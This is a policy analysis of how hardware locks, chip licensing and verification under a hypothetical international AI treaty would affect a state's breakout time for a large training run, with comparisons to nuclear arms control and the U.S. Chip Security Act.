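Even if nobody could break the locks, the example state would still have its 20,000 unlicensed chips. It could finish the 10^26 FLOP training run on those in about 145 days, so locks on the other 100,000 chips cannot delay the breakout beyond that. With 60,000 unlicensed chips the state would need 48 days, and with 5,000 about 19 months.

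### Where unlicensed chips come from

Most unlicensed chips would be ones that companies sold before licensing began. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, a figure they take from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends. None of these chips has a lock that a treaty could rely on. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Petrie's firmware update could add a lock to some existing chips, but a government that wanted a reserve could leave some of its chips undeclared.

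Smuggled chips are harder to count. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, relays an outside estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Indictments and press investigations have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which give a minimum, and researchers use statistical models to estimate the rest. *This Chip will Self-Destruct* (Kellerman) cites an earlier estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, or about 10 percent of China's capacity to train AI models. The higher estimates put that share at 40 percent. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged to a Senate committee on December 3 that smugglers are taking machines with Nvidia chips into China.

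Expiring licenses would work well against future smuggling, because a locked chip stops working when its license expires, wherever it is, but they would not affect chips that have already been smuggled. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that such chips are hard to trace or reclaim. They also describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly set up dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to fool inspectors after the real machines had gone to China.

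A state with its own chip industry can also make chips without locks. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. A 910C's rated speed is about 80 percent of an H100's, so that output would equal roughly 480,000 H100s a year, or 1,300 a day. Actual output may be lower, because Chinese chipmakers have struggled to get enough fast memory.

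If the example state had factories of that size and could put each day's output straight into the training run, a perfect lock on its existing chips would hold it up for much less time. With T as the breakout time in days:

- 20,000 × T + ½ × 1,300 × T² = 2.9 million chip-days
- T ≈ 53 days

This assumes that the factories could stop adding the lock on the first day. They could if the lock were in firmware. If it were in the chip's wiring, like Petrie's security blocks, engineers would first have to change the design, and making an advanced chip then takes about three months. If chips without locks began to arrive on day 90, the breakout would take about 118 days.

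Closed military data centers would probably be exempt from licensing. Licensing is less intrusive than inspection in one respect, since the state only has to exchange files with the approvers. But few governments would let foreigners switch off their military computers, so these chips may be the last to get locks. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worries about these data centers in *The Closing Window*. Other states cannot tell how many chips they hold, even if the number is small.

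Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis excludes the graphics cards in gaming computers. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top gaming card from 2022, has about a sixth of the H100's rated speed for AI training. The combined rated speed of 120,000 of them would match that of the example state's 20,000 unlicensed chips, but they would perform much worse in practice because each card has less than a third of an H100's memory and no comparably fast link to other cards. A treaty could probably leave them out for now, though better methods for training over slow connections would make them more useful.

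The table shows how quickly some of these stocks could finish the 10^26 FLOP run if every chip were as fast as an H100 and all of them worked together.

| Stock | Size in H100s | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|
| The example state's unlicensed chips | 20,000 | 145 days |
| Chips smuggled into China, 2024–2025 | 450,000 | 6 days |
| Huawei's planned 910C output for 2026 | 480,000 | 6 days |
| Chips that Epoch attributes to China | 1,120,000 | 2.6 days |

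The real times would be longer, because many of the chips in China are slower models and they belong to many different owners. But even at a fifth of an H100's speed, the 1.12 million chips would need only 13 days. A lock on new chips would therefore achieve little at first against a great power with a large stock of older ones, so the example state is a fairly easy case for a lock.

### A shrinking share and a constant amount

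New chips gradually outnumber old ones. Suppose a state has 20,000 chips when licensing begins, its total computing power doubles every year, and every new chip has a lock.

| Years since licensing began | Total, in H100s | Unlicensed chips | Unlicensed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | all |
| 1 | 40,000 | 20,000 | one half |
| 2 | 80,000 | 20,000 | one quarter |
| 3 | 160,000 | 20,000 | one eighth |

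The example state, with a sixth of its chips unlicensed, would be about two years and seven months into this process. The unlicensed share falls quickly, but the number of unlicensed chips stays the same until they wear out or someone removes them.

The share matters if the state is in a race. After three years, a rival with 160,000 working chips could do in 18 days what the state's unlicensed chips do in 145 days. The state would fall further behind every month, so it would have little reason to break out unless it could also unlock its locked chips.

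The amount of compute matters if a certain capability is dangerous regardless of what anyone else has. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could help design a biological weapon, a rival's larger fleet of chips would not make that model safer. Barnett makes the same point about tracking, since a state might account for nearly all of its chips and still have enough untracked ones for a large training run. Most treaty proposals that name a training limit express it as a fixed number of FLOP, so the amount is the relevant measure for them. The example state's unlicensed chips would pass Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a day and a half.

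Other states could reduce the supply of unlicensed chips by buying old ones, scrapping them or moving them abroad. If the example state gave up 10,000 unlicensed chips, half of its stock, a breakout would take 289 days instead of 145, assuming a perfect lock on the licensed chips. If the state could circumvent the lock in 30 days, giving up the same chips would lengthen the breakout only from 49 days to about 54. Collecting old chips is therefore most worthwhile once the locks on new ones are strong.

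### Smaller runs and models already trained

The 145 days will shrink as training methods improve. The next table uses the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, and keeps the example state's chips the same.

| Years from now | FLOP for the same capability | Breakout with no lock | Breakout with a perfect lock | Delay from the lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 24 days | 145 days | 121 days |
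| 1 | 3.3×10^25 | 8 days | 48 days | 40 days |
| 2 | 1.1×10^25 | 2.7 days | 16 days | 13 days |
| 3 | 3.7×10^24 | 0.9 days | 5.4 days | 4.5 days |

After three years, even a perfect lock would delay this capability by less than a week. *The Closing Window* reports estimates ranging from threefold a year, the rate used here, to sixtyfold. At sixtyfold, the unlicensed chips would need only 2.4 days after one year.

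A treaty could slow this progress by limiting research, and Barnett thinks governments would need some limits of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. These limits would be hard to enforce on AI systems that do research themselves. The goal in the table is also fixed, but a state that wanted to match the best model in the world might need more computing each year, and a lock would then keep more of its value.

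Locks are much less useful once a dangerous model exists. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on a single cluster of a few. The weights of the largest openly available models, the numbers that training produces, take up about one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold such a model. Two ordinary eight-chip servers would be enough, and their 16 chips are the most that the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues would allow outside a monitored site.

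With 20,000 unlicensed chips, the example state could run about 1,250 copies of a model this size, each serving many users or tasks at once. With all 120,000 chips, it could run 7,500. A perfect lock on the licensed chips would therefore cut the number of copies to a sixth, which might matter for a plan that needed enormous numbers of AI workers but would matter much less for one that needed a few good answers about a weapon.

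The state might already have the model when it leaves the treaty, having trained it before the treaty began or stolen it from another country. A promise to delete the model would not help much, because nobody can verify that every copy is gone. If the model could do AI research, the state could also use its 1,250 copies to develop cheaper training methods and shorten its breakout. Barnett therefore recommends preventing the training of such models, since controlling every small cluster that could run one would be far harder.

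### Looking for hidden chips

A treaty can only put locks on chips that its members know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

The difference comes mostly from the cooling equipment. A 10,000-chip facility can fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A 1,000-chip facility can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A 100-chip facility fits in a 12-meter container and has ordinary air conditioning.

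The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single study, in which Joshua Clymer built a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. The program found every facility in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed four, all well below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may detect more. A state trying to hide its data centers may also conceal them better than the unsuspecting owners in Clymer's sample. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the upper end would be difficult. A hidden stock of 100,000 could finish the 10^26 FLOP run in 29 days.

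Electricity records are another clue because data centers draw a steady load day and night, though cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories do too. A state preparing a breakout could also order utilities to withhold the records.

Investigators could also use sales records, building permits and whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch did not match to a particular company, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for worldwide. The example state would need only 2 percent of those to double its unlicensed stock.

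The physical methods all detect chips that are running, so a state saving chips for a breakout can leave them switched off. The example state's 20,000 unlicensed chips would fill 2,500 eight-chip servers, which would fit in an ordinary warehouse and need no cooling. Measuring how long a chip takes to answer a signal can show roughly where it is, but Avellar and Grunewald note that this method reveals little while chips are in transit or storage. The 10-megawatt limit therefore applies to secret training but not to a stockpile, which could be much larger without showing up on a satellite image.

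After leaving the treaty, the state would no longer need to hide these chips. It could install them in its declared data centers, where power and cooling would be available as soon as the licensed chips stopped. If moving them took two weeks, the breakout would take about 159 days instead of 145.

Random return requests, which Avellar and Grunewald propose for exports, might help with stored chips. The regulator names a few chips and tells the owner to send them back at short notice. An owner who has sold the chips or moved them to a secret site will struggle to comply. But the regulator can only request chips on its list.

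The best time to look for hidden chips is when the treaty begins, because hidden stocks cannot grow after that if every new chip goes to a monitored site. Koopmanschap and Barten think new chips are fairly easy to track. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten also consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today.

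States can see a treaty coming, which gives them time for the stockpiling that Barnett fears. If the example state bought 120,000 chips during two years of talks and hid one in ten, its unlicensed stock would grow from 20,000 to 32,000, and a perfect lock would hold the state back for 90 days instead of 145. A state that did not plan to break the treaty might also hide chips because it suspected its rivals, and a state that had hidden none could not easily prove it. Negotiators could reduce the incentive to hide chips by agreeing to register them before settling the rest of the treaty.

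### Would locks drive buyers away?

Governments may refuse to buy chips that foreigners can switch off. If they buy or build chips without locks instead, the locks will increase the number of unlicensed chips.

It has taken little to make China suspicious of American chips. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a slower chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips, and American experts who had supposedly said that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Five days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that such features would give hackers and hostile states a single weak point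 to attack.

Chinese authorities soon began discouraging companies from buying the H20. They also wanted to promote Chinese chips, so the alleged backdoors may have been partly a pretext. Still, they did this when no American law required even a tracking device.

Kellerman expects American allies to worry too. European governments already worry about their F-35 fighter jets, which depend on American maintenance, software and data even though they have no secret off-switch. Kellerman argues that being able to track and disable AI chips would give the United States enormous power over everyone who used them, but only as long as American companies dominated the market.

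The usual reply is that buyers can't get comparable chips elsewhere. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports stricter export controls, quotes the former American official Chris McGuire, who estimates that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. He expects them to be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Europe is even less likely to have a substitute soon. The European Union aims to make 20 percent of the world's chips by 2030, but Kellerman cites estimates that put it on course for 11.7 percent.

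This reply is stronger for companies than for governments. A company that needs five times as many chips, and the electricity to run them, will probably lose customers to its competitors. A government preparing for a possible breakout may accept the extra expense to get chips that nobody else can stop, and such governments may be the buyers a treaty most needs to restrain.

Even if a lock drove some buyers to unlicensed chips, it would still be better than no lock, at least in the short run. Suppose the example state replaced 40,000 of its licensed chips with unlicensed ones of equal total speed, so that half of its 120,000 had no lock. The breakout time would fall from 49 days to 39 with a 30-day lock, and from 145 days to 48 with a perfect lock, but both would still be longer than the 24 days without any lock. The more lasting harm would be a larger domestic chip industry, which could keep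 producing unlicensed chips after the state left the treaty.

If a treaty required every chipmaker in every member state to put locks on its chips, buyers could escape the locks only by finding a supplier outside the treaty. Buyers might also accept the locks more readily if member states shared the power to sign licenses than if the United States alone could switch the chips off. But if the United States puts locks on the chips it exports years before any treaty exists, buyers will have those years to look for alternatives.

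### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring a much milder measure. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make exporters check that advanced AI chips have not gone to forbidden countries. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several acceptable methods, including periodic audits, certificates from American companies that control the chips, and "ping-based" location checks, which time a signal's journey between the chip and a trusted server.

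*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism on exported chips that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". Companies would also have to report chips whose location they could not confirm, including cases with signs of tampering.

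None of these requirements involves disabling a chip. The bill lets the Commerce Department add "enhanced" mechanisms later, after an assessment that could take two years and a further period of up to two years. That might let a future administration propose locks, but these passages don't require it to.

The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. By December 2026 the bill was about to be added to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, agreed on December 3. The final text was due within days, and neither chamber had yet voted on it.

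The chip industry has objected even to tracking. In March 2026 its American trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026). On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for American government audits.

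*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China also condemned the Act and two related bills in July 2026. One of the related bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. A ban would keep China's stock of foreign chips smaller, but it would also mean fewer chips with locks in China. If the ban pushes Chinese companies toward Huawei, more of China's computing will run on chips whose design and firmware the Chinese government can control.

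The Chip Security Act could slow the growth of smuggled chip stocks. It would not restrain a state that openly broke a treaty, because that state could ignore the location checks. The Act also covers only exports, so it would not affect chips inside the United States. If a treaty came later, every chip exported under the Act without a lock would be unlicensed unless its owner accepted a firmware update. The Act would also allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman wants that record to be compulsory, because treaty inspectors could later use it to find chips that a government had not declared.

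## How much warning would verification alone give?

Location checks and chip reports cannot stop a breakout, but they can tell other states that one has begun. The time this gives them is a subtraction:

- warning time = breakout time − detection delay

The *detection delay* is the time from the start of the breakout until other states know about it. Without locks, the example state needs 24 days to finish its 10^26 FLOP training run, so even instant detection would give other states only 24 days of warning.

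| Detection delay | Share of the run already done | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.2 percent | 24 days |
| 7 days | 29 percent | 17 days |
| 30 days | all of it | none |

In the last case, the alarm comes six days after the run has finished. The state takes about six hours to pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, so only the one-hour alarm comes before it does.

Warning is useful only if it gives other states enough time to decide and act. If they need two weeks from the first alarm, an alarm delayed by an hour leaves them ten days to spare, and one delayed by a week leaves three. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) builds an economic model of an AI pause around the same condition, that detection and response together must take less time than a cheating country needs to catch up with the leader. Gan takes the idea from nuclear arms control. A 1989 American assessment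 of the START treaty on long-range weapons distinguished between collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

The second of these steps can be slow. Under the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues, a state accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the treaty's executive council then calls for an inspection of a suspected site, the state has another 24 hours to admit inspectors. Even if the council decided immediately, this would take six days, a quarter of the example state's run. The council must also agree unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues wanted a fast procedure, and their five-day limit is half the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for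 an explanation. They concede that five days may still be too long, and would let states skip the earlier steps in an emergency.

A warning of two or three weeks is too short for sanctions to do much damage. It could be enough for an ultimatum, cyberattacks on the project or air strikes on the data centers, all of which the draft treaty would permit as a last resort. A rival could also use the time to restart its own AI program. In June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites nine days after Israel began its own strikes, so governments can act that quickly if they have planned for it. The draft treaty would gather chips in declared sites partly to make them easier to watch and, if necessary, disable.

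### What sets the delay in a declared data center

A declared data center is one the state has reported to the treaty body. How soon outsiders notice a breakout there depends on which instruments they have in the building and whether the state is still pretending to comply.

The simplest methods need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras if the state lets them in. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include tamper-proof cameras and four include devices outside the chips that check how owners use the chips.

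Cameras and resident inspectors should notice within hours if a crew moves servers or cuts cables. But a rack of chips looks the same whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. A power meter shows how hard the chips are working, though a permitted job can use as much electricity as a forbidden one. Network measurements are more informative, because chips training one large model together exchange data constantly, while chips serving customers mostly work in small groups. The chips' own signed reports could describe the work most precisely, but only if the state cannot forge them. Researchers have already forged such reports on commercial processors.

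Inspectors who visit on a schedule give much less warning. If they come every 30 days, the state can start its run the day after they leave and finish before they return. Surprise visits are better but have to be frequent. With one every 30 days on average, inspectors have only a 28 percent chance of arriving during the first ten days of a run. To have a 90 percent chance of a visit within the first week, they would have to come about every three days, and they could just as well be stationed at the site permanently.

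Rarer checks may still deter a state. In the main example of Gan's model, a country six months behind a paused leader would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed development. Monitoring that takes 31 months on average to expose the cheating would be enough to deter it, because being caught in time would mean going back to a costly race. But such monitoring has only a 32 percent chance of detecting the cheating within the 12 months, so a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Reducing its chance of success to 10 percent would require monitoring that exposes the cheating in about five months on average, which is more than three times as much monitoring as either country in the example would pay for. The payoffs behind these figures are Gan's assumptions, but the difference between deterrence and warning does not depend on the exact numbers. Inspections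 designed only to discourage cheating may give a treaty body little warning when a state has decided to cheat regardless.

Other states might also notice preparations, which would lengthen their warning. Before a breakout, a state may bring chips out of storage, connect separate clusters or recall its researchers from abroad. The draft treaty requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, so an unannounced shipment would already be a violation. If other states understood such a sign ten days before the run began, they would have 34 days to act instead of 24. But they might misread it, since companies move chips and reorganize clusters for ordinary reasons.

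### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, sorts verification methods into six layers. Each layer should eventually be able to verify compliance by itself, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat undetected. The last column of the table covers what would remain of each layer if a state openly stopped cooperating.

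| Layer | Readiness | After the state stops cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing | Reports stop |
| Taps on the network between chips | Can be added to existing chips; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Data stop |
| Power meters and other sensors | Can be added to existing chips; they need trusted computers for the analysis | Data stop |
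| Whistleblower programs | Could start soon | Possible, but riskier for the whistleblower |
| Interviews with staff | Could start soon | End |
| National intelligence | In use today | Continues |

According to the paper, the three layers that rely on people should provide some assurance with little preparation. A state could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programs depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on whether those people can lie convincingly.

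The six layers are meant to catch projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The example state's run uses 120,000 chips for only 24 days. Interviews that gradually turn up inconsistencies could expose a six-month project in time but still be too late for this one.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, reached a similar view of the technology in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They judge that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. States would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and build a shared facility, checked by both sides, to analyze the results without revealing secrets. The group is less confident about agreements to detect and respond to AI emergencies, the category closest to breakout warning. They judge that states cannot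 verify these agreements today, and answer "Maybe" for five years from now. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, such as that developers will be able to spread large training runs across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency.

Little suggests that the technology has caught up since then. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, still describes mechanisms of varying maturity that need more research and testing. In *Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040 while inspectors count chips and audit data centers. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan needs declarations and new equipment covering about 99 percent of the world's AI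 computing, and that by the plan's own assessment many essential systems do not exist. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the American government to use its talks with China to prepare verification measures.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. It proposes giving inspectors physical access to a laboratory's hardware and read-only access to its internal logs and messages, which AI agents could search for signs of a violation. This would make an unapproved training run very hard to hide in a company that kept honest records. But a government preparing a breakout could keep a second set of records, or move the project to people whose messages the inspectors never see.

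Most of these readiness estimates are for confirming that a cooperating state obeys detailed rules about its computations, which requires tools that do not exist yet. Noticing an open breakout is easier, because inspectors can report by telephone that the state has expelled them. With today's methods, detection could therefore take a few hours if a state leaves openly, and weeks if it disguises the start of its run as permitted work.

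### Silence as an alarm

A state that leaves the treaty openly alerts the other members whether it lets its chips report the forbidden run or cuts off their reports. The RAND paper suggests that a treaty could define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and notes that nuclear inspectors already treat such refusal as a sign that a state is hiding something.

North Korea shows that verification can expose a breach quickly, but that the warning may achieve little. In December 2002 the country removed International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) seals and cameras from its nuclear complex at Yongbyon and expelled the inspectors. The rest of the world knew within days. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. Other governments had almost four years of warning and did not stop it.

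An AI breakout would leave far less time to find out whether an alarm was real, and when chips stopped reporting, the cause would usually be innocent. Chips fail every day in a large data center, so one chip that stops reporting is not evidence of a breakout. A whole building that stops reporting is more alarming, but a fire, a cut cable or a bad software update could also cause that.

If a treaty monitored 500 data centers and each lost its connection for an hour or more once a year, other states would get more than one false alarm a day. They could wait 24 hours before treating an outage as serious. If only one outage in a hundred lasted that long, they would get only five false alarms a year but lose one day of warning. For the example state that seems worthwhile, since 23 days would remain. A year later, when its breakout time would be eight days, losing one day would matter much more.

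Checking independent channels can distinguish an accident from a breakout faster than waiting. If the chips have stopped reporting but a resident inspector answers the phone and the cameras still work, the cause is probably a technical fault. A technical fault is unlikely if every channel from every site fails in the same hour. Satellites can also show whether a building that has stopped reporting is still giving off heat.

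A direct line between governments would help too. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September the two countries agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. An honest state could use such a channel to invite inspectors to a silent data center the same day, but a dishonest one could use it to stall. It could also stage several harmless outages in the months before its breakout so that other states paid less attention to the real one.

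Once the monitors are gone, the other states can no longer see how far the run has got. They have to estimate it from what they knew before, so an accurate earlier count of the state's chips is still valuable. If they believe the state has 60,000 chips when it has 120,000, they will expect the run to take 48 days when it will take only 24. They may then plan a response for day 30, six days after the run has finished. A hidden cluster would cause the same mistake.

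### What nuclear inspectors aim for

The idea of designing a treaty around breakout time comes from nuclear diplomacy. In the 2015 agreement with Iran, six world powers wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, the American government estimated that Iran would need two to three months. It argued that a year would give other countries time to detect a breakout, try diplomacy and sanctions, and use force if those failed.

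The extra months came from physical limits. Iran cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100, and its stock of low-enriched uranium from roughly 10,000 kilograms to 300. Inspectors could visit the main enrichment plant every day, which kept the detection delay short but would not have lengthened the breakout. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran rebuilt its capacity, and by July 2024 the American secretary of state put the breakout time at one or two weeks.

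The deal set up a dispute procedure of up to 24 days for suspicious sites that Iran had not declared. Critics considered this slow, but it was a small part of a year. The example state could finish its entire training run before the same procedure ended.

The IAEA's routine goals follow similar reasoning. The agency estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb, and sets a deadline for detecting a diversion to match:

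| Material | Time to convert it | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not yet used in a reactor | Days to weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

These goals do not guarantee any warning. A state that diverted plutonium metal could have bomb parts in about ten days, so inspectors could meet their one-month goal and still be too late. The agency counts on the risk of early detection to deter states, much as in Gan's model. For an AI treaty, a detection goal equal to the breakout time would give no useful warning. If other states need two weeks to respond, the example state's 24 days leave ten days for detection.

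An AI goal would also have to change over time. The IAEA has been able to keep its goals for decades because the amount of uranium a bomb needs is fixed by physics, but the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. If it kept falling threefold a year, a detection delay of one week would leave 17 days of warning now, one day next year and none after that.

Growing computing power also shortens the time a rival needs to catch up, even if nobody improves the methods. In Gan's main example, computing power doubles every six months while the two countries pause. The rival's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. Detection after ten months would therefore be early enough at the start of the pause but too late a year into it. If the rival were still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader,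 it would need only 4.4 months even at the start of the pause. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant to slow both trends. It bans research into better training methods and lets the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no state can build up a stock for a rapid breakout.

### Notice periods and breakout targets

Several AI proposals specify how long a state's departure should take. The figures range from four months to three years, partly because they measure different things.

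Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice of withdrawal. During that year the departing state would have to move its AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment to places abroad that the council approves, or permanently disable them under supervision. The year is meant to give it enough time to do this, so that the other members have no reason to attack it after it leaves. This is a long notice period for arms control. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days, although the Outer Space Treaty also requires a year. A state that complied would leave the treaty with almost no means of training a large model.

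Finke limits the notice period to four months to protect the state that leaves, whereas the 12 months of Scher and colleagues protect the states that stay. In Finke's scenario, a country outside the treaty has acquired enough chips for a frontier training run and begun to build a data center for them. A member that wants to stay ahead must be free to resume its own development before the data center is finished, so the notice period matches the fastest construction so far. Four months is fairly short, since about 72 percent of the 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites have a longer notice period.

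Neither notice period restrains a state that ignores it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. When North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003, it claimed that only one day of the three months was left, because it had given notice in 1993 and suspended the withdrawal just before it took effect. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognize the withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea still has its weapons. If the example state announced its departure and started training the same afternoon, the others would have 24 days whether the treaty required four months' notice or 12.

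Scher and colleagues know this and list stronger options that their draft leaves out. The United States and China could each install switches in the other's data centers to shut them down permanently, require licenses from several states to keep new chips running, or move important data centers to third countries, whose governments could confiscate them if a member left.

A target for breakout time is harder for a state to ignore, because it depends on what the state owns, not on what it has promised. An essay posted online in September 2026 argues for a breakout time of at least two to three years, on the model of the Iran deal. It counts AI as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons. The author expects any estimate to be badly off and mainly wants to be sure that slow institutions have one real year to react. The world could cope if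 an estimate of three years turned out to be one year, but if the estimate were only one year, the real time might be four months.

AI breakout times are hard to estimate because a more capable model helps its makers build the next one faster. By contrast, enriching the second half of a bomb's uranium takes about as much work as enriching the first. In Gan's model, which uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, full-speed development takes 18 months to get from AI that automates the programming side of AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half takes about 15 months and the second only three. A treaty that froze development at the halfway point would thus have a breakout time of three months at most, even though the frozen models would still be far from the final goal.

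The essay would meet its target by limiting chips and by destroying the weights of the most capable existing models, so that every state had to start further back. It would allow more chips if the permitted models were weaker, and tighten the limits again if someone leaked a better training method. For the example state's 10^26 FLOP run, the chip limits would be severe:

| Breakout time | Working chips the state could keep |
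|---|---|
| 24 days | 120,000 |
| 1 year | 7,900 |
| 2 years | 4,000 |
| 3 years | 2,600 |

Even a perfect lock on the 100,000 licensed chips would not meet the lowest of these targets, because the 20,000 unlicensed chips would finish the training run in 145 days. The table also assumes that training methods do not improve. If they improved threefold a year, the limits would have to be much lower.

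### If the model already exists

All of these figures assume that the state needs a long training run. It might not need one if the treaty lets states keep their best models for ordinary services and those models are good enough to do AI research or design a weapon. The state could then switch as many as 7,500 running copies to the forbidden project on the day it broke the treaty.

The warning time would then depend on how long the models took to produce something dangerous, which nobody can calculate from a chip count. If they took five days, an alarm after one hour would give other states almost five days' warning, but an alarm after a week would come too late. If they took two years, even a month's delay in the alarm would hardly matter.

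Detection would also be harder. Scher and colleagues' plan for monitoring chips starts with checking whether they are training new models or running existing ones. A state that moves its models from customer service to weapons research is still only running existing models, and it may use the same chips and buildings and about as much electricity. To detect the change, inspectors would have to know what people were asking the models to do. They could read the logs, as AI Frontiers suggests, but this would expose the private requests of companies, citizens and government departments, and a state could keep its secret requests out of the logs. The state might not even have to expel the inspectors, in which case detection could be delayed until a whistleblower came forward.

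The state could also combine the two methods by having its models improve the training process before it starts a run. Suppose the forbidden model needs 10^27 FLOP, ten times the usual example. With today's methods, the state's 120,000 chips would take 241 days. If the models cut the compute needed sixtyfold a year, the highest estimate that *The Closing Window* reports, the state would finish soonest by spending about three months on research and then three on training. The breakout would take 178 days, giving other states 63 fewer days of warning. At the usual threefold improvement a year, waiting would only delay the finish, so the state would start training at once.

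Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop before anyone trains such models. If one already exists, they write, a treaty would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, and the controls would have to be more invasive than those in their draft. Verification under a treaty signed after that point might still detect an open breakout within an hour, but it could not guarantee detection before the harm occurred.

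## Which design leaves other states better placed?

Verification could expose an open breakout within hours, but the example state would still finish its run in 24 days. A lock can lengthen that time, but the state could break it without other states knowing. The lock's value therefore depends on how likely it is that the state has already done so.

### The combined timeline

Suppose every licensed chip has seven days of allowance left when the breakout begins, and the state runs its unlicensed chips from the first day. The run takes about 2.89 million chip-days, where a chip-day is one day's work by one H100. If the licensed chips stop after seven days, the 120,000 chips, licensed and unlicensed, will have done 840,000 chip-days by then.

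| Lock | How the state completes 2.89 million chip-days | Breakout time | Warning time if others notice on day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120,000 chips throughout | 24 days | 19 days |
| Defeated on day 90 | 840,000 in the first week, 1.66 million on unlicensed chips, then 390,000 on all chips | 93 days | 88 days |
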